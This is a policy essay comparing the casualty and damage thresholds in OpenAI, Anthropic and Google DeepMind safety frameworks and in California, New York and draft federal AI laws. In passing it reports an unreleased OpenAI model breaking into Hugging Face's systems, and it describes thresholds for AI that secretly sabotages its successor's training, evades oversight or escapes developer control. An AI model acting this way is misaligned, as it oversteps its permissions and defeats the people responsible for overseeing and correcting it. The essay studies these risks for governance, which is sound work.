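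Radsch's objection applies to the cutoff itself, because a framework meant for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths would leave out harm to one child even if OpenAI still tracked persuasion. Mowshowitz's argument does not require a lower cutoff, but it does require AI to become far more persuasive than a newspaper column. The difficulty of testing persuasion is a weak reason to drop it altogether, because OpenAI created its Research Categories partly for abilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously, and it did not include persuasion among them.

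### What the framework guarantees

Coggins and colleagues compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from published research into 24 categories. They found that OpenAI plans to test for some risks in three categories and to research some risks in three more. The other 18 include discrimination, privacy, false information, fraud and unsafe reliance on AI, mostly harms that happen often and to one person at a time. Even within weapons and cyberattacks, the framework has no tests for help with high explosives or lethal autonomous weapons.

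Coggins and colleagues also sorted the framework's provisions by how binding they are, from actions it allows to actions it requires, and found that it does not require OpenAI to evaluate any risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its advice or decide without it. The board may reverse the chief executive's decision. They therefore conclude that the framework does not guarantee any safety practice.

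By that standard, hardly any voluntary company policy guarantees anything. The count of categories is more informative about the cutoff, but it doesn't show that OpenAI ignores the other 18. Coggins and colleagues themselves note that the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for invented facts, unfair bias and prohibited content, among other problems. It did this outside the framework, which has no specific safeguards for such risks and sets no level at which they would delay a release.

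### Where frequency counts

OpenAI takes frequency into account for some dangers. It associates a high biological or chemical capability with the harm of a significant rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks using known agents, and a high cyber capability with automation that increases "the volume of existing cyberattacks". One of its Research Categories covers a model that can survive and copy itself without human help, and whose crimes "collectively" amount to severe harm.

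A chemical attack that kills 20 people is far below the cutoff, and it would take 100 such attacks to kill 2,000. If the average cyberattack costs its victim $200,000, a million attacks would do $200 billion of damage. OpenAI may instead have had in mind that more attacks make an enormous one more likely. That reading does not fit the model that copies itself, because its crimes are added together.

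OpenAI therefore counts separate events together toward the cutoff in at least one case. It gives no reason for treating accidental deaths among ordinary users, such as those from hazard B, differently.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with much lower figures. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

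| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands dead or gravely injured (at least 2,000) | More than 50 dead | About 40 times |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars (at least $200 billion) | $1 billion | 200 times |
| How to count | Not specified | Single incident | |

Under the looser reading by Coggins and colleagues, the Preparedness Framework's limits are 20 times the newer document's for people and 100 times for money. If OpenAI regards harm at the human and financial limits as equally bad, $100 million of damage counts the same as one death or grave injury in the Preparedness Framework, and $20 million counts the same as one death in the newer document. Both figures are many times the roughly £2 million per prevented death used in British government appraisals, so a disaster that causes only financial damage has to be very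 large to qualify.

The newer document's limits are lower than the Preparedness Framework's, but they do not cover everything the older ones might, because the newer numerical limit applies to single incidents. An AI-assisted attack on a chemical plant that kills 200 people in an afternoon exceeds the new limit but not the old one. If 200 people die one at a time over a year, the deaths reach neither limit. If 5,000 die one at a time, the deaths might count under the Preparedness Framework, which has no single-incident rule, but would still not reach the newer document's numerical limit.

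The newer document sets out how OpenAI meets its legal duties under California's law on frontier AI, the source of the lower cutoff, and under the European Union's code of practice. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, describes the company's own approach. When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its work on the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. It also warned that the two documents might define catastrophic risk differently. The Preparedness Framework may well be stricter than the law on when to halt development, but it requires far more deaths before a harm counts.

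The much lower cutoff has changed the capability thresholds less than one might expect. The new document has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. Tier 2 repeats the Preparedness Framework's high threshold almost word for word, and tier 3 repeats its critical threshold. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks also match the old levels closely. If a model gave a trained chemist minor help with an attack that killed 60 people, the attack would exceed the new cutoff of 50 deaths, but the model would be in tier 1, the lowest, because that tier covers minor help to experts.

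The new document adds a category for "harmful manipulation," which includes election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the old document thirteen months earlier. It has not set any tiers for the new category and describes its approach as exploratory. As in its 2025 plan, it believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

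Smaller incidents may get some attention under a separate response plan, which OpenAI says covers a broad range of safety incidents, including those it must report by law. Staff assess possible incidents found through monitoring, user complaints or the press, investigate where necessary, and then decide whether the law requires a report. OpenAI could therefore fix a problem internally, without any public record, if the incident falls below the legal threshold.

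### The rewrite of August 2026

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. The dollar limit does date from 2023, but the five criteria and the figure of "thousands" date from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building.

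The decision was a response to an unreleased OpenAI model breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early tests suggesting that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, the 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's announcement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards for training and release together and to suit more capable models. The announcement covers monitoring, security and the behaviour of models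 during training, and contains no new figure for deaths or damage.

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the critical level, but Astra seems to have reached it first. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first critical model and still referred readers to the 2025 framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning structured safety documents for training runs. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards from research to release. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so its cutoff is still thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

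## Anthropic and Google DeepMind's limits on what a model can do

Anthropic began with nearly the same figures as OpenAI and has since dropped them. In version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of a catastrophe. In version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the company defines catastrophe without figures. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no figure for "severe" harm either. Both companies look mainly at what a model can do, and plan stronger safeguards for models that reach listed abilities.

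### Anthropic's definition since 2023

The figures in version 1.0 were examples of scale, not a strict minimum. In a footnote, Anthropic added that the worst catastrophes could be much larger, and that it was counting only direct damage, not "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role". The definition would therefore have covered a chatbot that designed a nerve agent if the attack killed thousands, but probably not one that wrote speeches for a politician who later started a war, regardless of the death toll.

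Anthropic's version 2.0, published in October 2024, left both figures out of its introduction and capability thresholds. The company still promised to guard against "catastrophic harm", but it now specified abilities, such as helping someone with a basic technical background to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's changelog describes eleven notable changes in that version but does not mention the removal of the figures. Version 2.2, from May 2025, has no casualty or dollar figure in its introduction, glossary or detailed thresholds.

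In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and redefined "catastrophic risk", this time without numbers. The term now means the gravest harm that advanced AI could do, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it is using the term in its plain meaning. It addresses specific legal limits, such as California's, in a separate document.

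Anthropic's current policy gives no numerical cutoff, but it uses COVID-19 as a benchmark for novel chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, these weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of the pandemic. In version 3.4, the consequences need only be "comparable to or worse than" the pandemic's. Official counts put COVID-19 deaths at about seven million, so even the version 3.4 threshold is roughly 3,500 times the 2,000 deaths that "thousands" implies. For existing weapons, Anthropic's threshold refers to "serious potential for catastrophic damages" without a comparison.

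| Version | Date | Harm the policy is meant to prevent | Casualty or dollar figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Large-scale devastation directly caused by a model | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | "Catastrophic harm" | None in the introduction or thresholds |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | "Catastrophic harm" | None in the introduction, glossary or thresholds |
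| 3.0 | February 2026 | Existential threats, destabilised global systems and the like | None, but novel weapons must be far worse than COVID-19 |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.0 | None, but novel weapons must be at least comparable to COVID-19 |

### Harms outside Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for existing types and one for novel types. The third covers AI systems that are trusted with sensitive work and could carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that could replace large teams of researchers. No threshold covers cyberattacks or persuasion. In version 2.2, Anthropic had listed cyberattacks as an area to investigate and judged persuasion too poorly understood to include.

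Anthropic can still delay a model over a danger that has no threshold. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported in November that the company was delaying a release to strengthen its safeguards against hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. This was a large concession for a company racing its rivals, but outsiders had no published limit on hacking ability from which to predict it.

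For smaller harms, Anthropic relies on its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and on research into AI's effects on society. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) put the rules against fake accounts and fabricated news sites in one section, after the company found that state media outlets and commercial firms had used its Claude models to run them. The old rules already banned this use. Like OpenAI's terms of service, the Usage Policy binds customers and doesn't set a condition for releasing a model.

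In versions 1.0 and 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic set a minimum standard for its Usage Policy by committing to enforce rules against uses that could cause "direct and severe harm to individuals". Such harm had no effect on the capability thresholds. Version 3.4 mentions the Usage Policy but sets no minimum for what it must prohibit, so Anthropic could apparently now relax its rules on harm to individuals without departing from its scaling policy.

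### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. It focuses on "possible severe risks stemming from high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models", and the company says Google's other responsibility and safety practices address other risks. The framework does not list those other risks or describe how Google decides whether they are serious enough to delay a release.

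Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, the company traces the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need. The five levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, a substantial acceleration of AI research, and the full automation of that research. If a model reaches one, the company must prepare a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model widely.

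Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels for "significant but not severe" harm. One applies to a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack on that smaller scale. The other applies to a model that understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

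It is unclear whether these levels widen the framework or only provide an earlier warning. In April 2026, Flynn, King and Dragan added a note to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) saying that the new levels would help the company spot "less extreme risks sooner", which suggests both. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, emphasises that assessment now starts before a model reaches a critical level.

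However, the framework already had a separate early warning, an alert threshold set slightly below each critical level so that staff know when a model may soon reach it. Reaching a tracked level has consequences even if the model never goes further. For example, a model might be able to help a small group carry out a chemical attack that killed 20 people, but nothing larger. If Google DeepMind regarded 20 deaths as significant, it would have to assess its safeguards and find the remaining risk acceptable before a general release, but it would not need a safety case.

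The tracked levels therefore lower the minimum size of harm, but only in two areas the framework already covered. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no tracked level. Google DeepMind may add more, but so far it has not extended the framework to discrimination, self-harm or intimate images.

The critical level for manipulation comes closer to covering frequent harms. Google DeepMind added it in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, and still calls it exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". One conversation that talks someone out of their savings does little damage to a country, but a million could do a great deal, and the framework has no rule against adding up harm from separate incidents. However, the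 category covers only deliberate misuse, so it would exclude the harm if a chatbot encouraged a lonely user's delusions without anyone intending it to.

Google DeepMind also writes that the dangers at its tracked and critical levels "by definition pose the greatest risks of harm". That does not follow if risk means severity combined with probability. In the opening example, hazard B has forty times as many expected deaths as hazard A, but A is much more likely to count as severe because it could kill 5,000 people at once.

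### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

Anthropic's threshold for existing weapons shows where its framework leaves out a frequent harm. The threshold starts from a threat scenario, which in version 2.2 of the framework involved attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise. Science degrees are common, so a public chatbot that made up for the missing expertise could greatly increase the number of people able to build a weapon.

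The test then compares what such people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic conceded that this comparison is hard to make. It kept a confidential list of abilities that would call for stronger protection. If it could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

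When a model crosses the threshold, the safeguards apply. They include classifiers (automated filters for dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, and security measures against theft of the model. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past the filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company completed an automated system intended to find weaknesses at least as well as all those outsiders combined.

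Since version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic has separated its own plans from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. It still plans to maintain or improve its current protections against existing weapons, whatever its competitors do.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives bad cleaning advice, and 200 people a year die after mixing bleach with another product in a closed bathroom. This is hazard B with a toxic gas as the cause. Anthropic excludes it at the first step, when choosing threat scenarios, because there is no attacker and no single accident is a catastrophe.

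The later steps would not catch the mistaken cleaning advice either. The test measures how much a model helps someone who wants to build a weapon, whereas the cleaning advice is an error that a more capable model should make less often. The filters are designed to detect people seeking weapons, and these users want to clean a bathroom. Even if Anthropic lowered its definition of catastrophe to a single death, the framework would not cover the accidents until someone wrote a scenario for them and a test that measured errors.

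Google DeepMind similarly starts by considering a wide range of risks and keeping those that could be significant or severe. Its staff also learn from incidents after release, but the framework mentions only incidents in the areas it already covers, so there is no obvious way for a series of accidental poisonings to inform later assessments.

### Why developers test abilities instead of estimating risk

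METR lists capability thresholds first among the elements common to twelve developers' policies. The main alternative is a risk threshold, which limits the probability of a given amount of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not increase by more than a set number of percentage points the chance that cybercriminals do a certain amount of damage.

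They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because these limit risk directly, but also harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore proposed that a company set risk thresholds, use them to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds, which could play a more direct part in decisions if risk estimates improved.

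A limit on risk lets a company calculate how effective its safeguards must be, but the result depends on how many people attempt an attack. Suppose the limit on the added risk of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000 a year. Tests suggest that a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If 100 people try each year, the model adds an expected 0.009 attacks a year, which is 90 times the limit, so the safeguards have to stop about 99% of attempts. If only one person tries each year, the same model is just within the limit without any safeguards.

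Tests can roughly estimate an attempt's chance of success, but not how many people will try. The Frontier Model Forum similarly found risk thresholds hard to apply because most estimates lack historical data. A capability threshold lets a developer act on the part of the risk it can measure before release.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted the capability thresholds without publishing the numerical limits on risk that were supposed to inform them. They consider probability later, and describe it mostly in words. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", it considers the strength of its safeguards, the size of the release and how often related incidents have happened. It may also accept more risk from a model if rivals already offer similar abilities with weaker protection. In its headings, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes some kinds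 of misalignment as "very unlikely" and some catastrophic harms as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic has published no numerical limit that readers could use to judge whether "somewhat likely" is good enough.

The lack of historical data justifies avoiding precise probabilities for a man-made pandemic, but not for accidents that happen every other day. For a chatbot with 100 million users, hazard B comes to two deaths a year per million users. A company could set a limit of one per million, count the deaths it learned of and see that it had exceeded the limit. It would have to establish whether the chatbot contributed to each death, and it would miss some cases, but drug regulators face the same problems with side effects and still collect reports and withdraw medicines. The case for capability thresholds is therefore weakest for the frequent harms that these frameworks leave out.

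### What a missing number changes

Anthropic probably raised the minimum size of harm when it replaced the figures in its definition with words. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, so a similar attack that a model directly caused would have met the 2023 definition. Whether it would meet the current one is debatable. An attack on that scale doesn't threaten humanity's survival, but the 2001 attacks led to two decades of war, which some people would call a destabilisation of global systems.

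The current policy is broader in other ways. Anthropic no longer limits its definition to direct damage, and the sabotage threshold covers an AI system that secretly tampers with the training of its successor. Nobody would be hurt at the time, but the tampering could raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. A death toll would be a poor measure of that danger, or of the harm from a coup in which few people died. This is a reasonable argument for describing severity in words, although it does not rule out giving figures as well.

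Google DeepMind's lack of numerical cutoffs affects how much protection a model needs. In 1995 a religious sect released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and sending about 5,000 to hospital. If a model could help someone repeat that attack, the company would have to decide whether the harm was "significant" or "severe". Only severe harm calls for a safety case and a recommended level of security against theft. The outside reviewers of the company's earlier safety case had to write their own definition of severe harm. The attack would have met that definition because it caused thousands of casualties, although its death toll was well below the reviewers' cutoff of 100.

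An outsider could therefore disagree with Google DeepMind's classification but could not show that it broke the company's own rule. Anthropic's 2023 wording avoided most of this problem by giving the figures as examples. Readers could compare a borderline case with them, and Anthropic could still include a danger that can't be measured in deaths.

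## California's limit of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident

The California Legislature's law on frontier AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, includes the numerical cutoffs that Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave out. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The definition also includes several conditions besides size, which matter more than the numbers for many everyday harms.

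SB 53 requires developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines which risks the framework must cover. It also limits whistleblower protection, because the law protects an employee who warns of a danger to the public only if the danger amounts to a catastrophic risk or the company has broken the law. An engineer who reported that a chatbot was causing users' deaths in separate incidents might have to rely on other employment law.

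### The conditions in the definition

A September 2025 California State Assembly analysis sets out the definition clause by clause. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which excludes freak accidents and trivial risks. Legislators attached no probability to either word, so a company has to judge whether a 1 in 100,000 chance is material.

The risk must also come from a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. As in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the model's contribution does not have to be essential.

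The casualty limit counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an explosion that kills 5 people and seriously injures 46 exceeds it, but one that kills 50 and injures nobody does not. Exceeding either the casualty limit or the property limit is enough, but the law doesn't combine the two. A cyberattack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of equipment would therefore exceed neither limit.

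Finally, the model has to do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, also lists exclusions, such as lawful activity by the federal government and information that is already public. The exclusion for public information applies even if a chatbot gives a poisoner a recipe, as long as the recipe is available in any university library.

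Each condition can exclude a harm that meets all the others.

| Condition | A case that fails only this condition |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | An agent escapes its developer's control and causes a train crash that kills 60 people, by a route nobody could have anticipated |
| Frontier model | A small, cheap model attacks a dam's control system unsupervised, and the flood kills 200 people |
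| Material contribution | An agent breaks into a waterworks unsupervised, but an unrelated pump failure poisons 60 people that day |
| More than 50 people or $1 billion | An unsupervised cyberattack on a hospital kills 50 patients |
| Single incident | An unsupervised agent steals $100,000 from each of 20,000 people, in unconnected thefts over a year |
| Listed conduct | An AI controller at a chemical plant misreads a pressure gauge, and the explosion kills 80 people |

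The chemical plant accident is the most surprising exclusion. Misreading a gauge is a mistake, which is not enough for murder or assault, and a controller that does so has not escaped anyone's control. The accident therefore falls outside the definition whether it kills 80 people or 8,000. SB 53 applies its severity cutoff only to harms involving weapons, crimes or loss of control, so it leaves out ordinary malfunctions of any size.

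Hazard B from the opening example, which kills 200 people a year one at a time, does not meet the law's single-incident rule. If the deaths come from bad advice about cleaning products, the law would exclude them even without that rule, because giving bad advice is not on its list of conduct.

### 25,000 frauds make $1 billion

Fraud is a better test of the single-incident rule because the listed crimes include theft by false pretences. It is also one of the few frequent AI harms with an official figure. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the American public, first counted AI-linked losses separately in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, victims mentioned AI in 22,364 complaints and lost more than $893 million.

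Losses averaged about $40,000 per complaint, so it would take about 25,000 such losses to reach $1 billion. Even if all of the year's measured losses had come from a single incident, they would have fallen $107 million short of California's limit.

The true losses are probably higher. The FBI acknowledged that its figure could be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported, and a victim who hears a cloned voice may never learn that it was a clone. If the count missed only a tenth of the total, the total would be almost $1 billion. The count could also include some losses by mistake, since a victim can blame AI for a call that a human made.

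In the same FBI report, losses from all online crime total $20.877 billion across just over a million complaints. That total includes the $893 million, but nobody has shown that AI played a part in the rest. Victims lost $8.6 billion to investment scams, the costliest type, and the FBI linked $632 million of that, or about 7%, to AI. Citing the full $8.6 billion as the cost of AI scams would overstate the measured figure more than thirteenfold.

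| Losses reported to the FBI for 2025 | Amount | Measured as AI-linked? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints that mention AI | $893 million | Yes |
| Investment scams that mention AI | $632 million, part of the $893 million | Yes |
| All investment scams | $8.6 billion | Only in part |
| All online crime | $20.877 billion | Only in part |

Suppose a gang uses a cloned voice to persuade a woman that her grandson is in jail and needs $40,000. The risk of such a call is foreseeable, and the clone materially contributes to the theft. But the loss is far below $1 billion, and other victims' losses can't be added to it because each is a separate incident. The gang also chose the victim, wrote the script and collected the money, so the model acted under human oversight. If a small specialised program produced the voice, no frontier model was involved either.

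Even if California added up every loss in a year, its definition would still exclude most AI-assisted fraud, because people run the scams. The single-incident rule would matter only if an AI agent ran the whole scheme by itself. Such an agent could steal $40,000 from each of 30,000 people, a total of $1.2 billion, without meeting the definition if each theft counted as a separate incident.

### When many cyberattacks are one incident

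SB 53 does not define "single incident". In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from one company's network to the next, and the White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion. Most people would call this one incident, even though it hit thousands of organisations, because the damage came from one release of one program. But a criminal group might instead break into 500 companies over two years, using a different weakness each time, and cost each of them $2.5 million. The total would be $1.25 billion, but it would be hard to describe the break-ins as a single incident.

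AI agents could produce many cases in between. For example, an unsupervised agent might exploit a flaw in a popular payroll program to take $400,000 from each of 3,000 employers over a weekend. A prosecutor could call this one incident because one agent exploited one flaw, while the developer's lawyers could argue that each company's break-in was a separate incident. The losses total $1.2 billion, which exceeds the limit only if the thefts count as a single incident.

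The FBI's figures suggest that a single ordinary intrusion would rarely reach California's limit. IC3 lists $435 million in losses from data breaches for all of 2025, less than half the limit, and a further $1.3 billion from breaches of personal data. Neither figure is specific to AI. Victims do not report every break-in, and the losses they report may not include the cost of lost business.

A reasonable argument for counting each incident separately is that a product with hundreds of millions of users will eventually be connected to more than 50 serious injuries, as cars and ladders are. If every such total counted as a catastrophe, the term would always apply to every large AI company and would no longer help anyone set priorities.

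That argument works better for ladders than for AI models. A broken rung on one ladder does not weaken other ladders, but millions of people use the same model, so one flaw can injure many of them. A yearly limit on casualties from a single flaw would count those injuries together without including unrelated accidents. It would also suit the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy, and a series of small harms with a common cause is useful evidence.

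### California laws without a minimum

California has passed laws on specific uses of AI as well as on frontier models, and these other laws cover many of the smaller harms. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, notes that some states are considering bills on frontier models, while others concentrate on uses such as companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a friendship with a user. Operators must have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to a crisis service. When the operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. An injured user can sue for their actual losses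 or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 sets no minimum number of victims, so one injured person is enough for a lawsuit. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This is close to the frequency data a safety engineer would ask for, although it counts warnings rather than injuries. The law does not cover customer service bots, and it would not help someone harmed by bad advice on cleaning products.

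For those users, California relies on ordinary lawsuits. A separate law, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The family of someone poisoned in a bathroom would still have to prove that the system's advice caused the death and that the company was at fault. AB 621 strengthened the right of people shown in fake sexual images to sue anyone who makes the images or knowingly helps spread them. State employment rules in force since October 2025 apply discrimination law to recruitment software, so an applicant with a foreign name has a remedy even though no property has been damaged.

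California's penal code already made it a crime to swindle a retired teacher out of $40,000, with or without a cloned voice. But SB 53 does not require the model's developer to plan for such scams before releasing the model. Most of these other laws apply after somebody has been hurt. The main exception is SB 243, which requires an operator to have its procedure in place beforehand.

### How legislators arrived at the numbers

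California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, had a lower damage threshold and much stricter duties than SB 53. It covered "critical harm", which included mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill gave no number for mass casualties. Damage from a series of cyberattacks could count together, such as several related attacks on power stations. The bill also included other grave harms of comparable severity, whereas SB 53 has a closed list.

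SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill also provided for outside audits and required operators of large computer clusters to be able to shut down a customer's training run. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, a year before he signed SB 53. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. The size of the harm was not central to his objections. SB 53 also applies only to the largest models, though the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers might later pose catastrophic risks and that these might require another law.

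New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments halved the casualty limit and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

| Bill | People | Money | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
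| SB 53, July 2025 version | More than 100 | $1 billion | Publish safety plans |
| SB 53, as signed | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Publish safety plans and follow them |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| RAISE, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Publish safety plans and follow them |

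The July figure for SB 53 comes from another California State Assembly analysis, which described the risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths. By September the limit was 50 people killed or seriously injured. Legislators do not seem to have published a calculation behind either number or a reason for the change. New York's change is easier to explain because Hochul presented the amended law as a shared benchmark with California.

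Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, describes the limits as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. Opponents of a low limit could also frighten legislators with stories about what might count. Consistent with this account, the final law in both states has half the casualty limit of the earlier version, but neither law stops a release. A company has less reason to fight over a limit of 50 or 100 when the consequence is having to publish a plan.

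These thresholds have since become standard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that all current US frontier AI bills define catastrophe by more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois has also passed a law modelled on California's.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page draft never mentions Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but a company spokesperson said it represented Anthropic's policy proposals (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*).

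Anthropic's leaked draft bill repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the single-incident rule. California uses the limit to determine what a company must write about, while the draft also uses it to determine when the government can stop a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed one of the two limits, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

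The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, initially for 45 days. Officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). Independent evaluators would examine each covered model every 180 days and report any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The draft is broader than SB 53 in that it covers models trained with a tenth as much computation.

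In exchange, states would lose the power to make their own rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by AI developers. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would displace SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. California could no longer require a published plan for preventing a biological attack. States would keep their laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection, so California could still penalise the operator of a companion chatbot for harm to one child.

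Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. That bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, but it would set standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Hashim objects that Commerce could never set its own standards, so only Congress could tighten the rules. But he thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

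The strongest objections concern the court. Judges would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft does not tell judges to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He believes the draft would probably make a blocking order harder to obtain than it is now.

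Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. He compared this standard to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer, and that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards.

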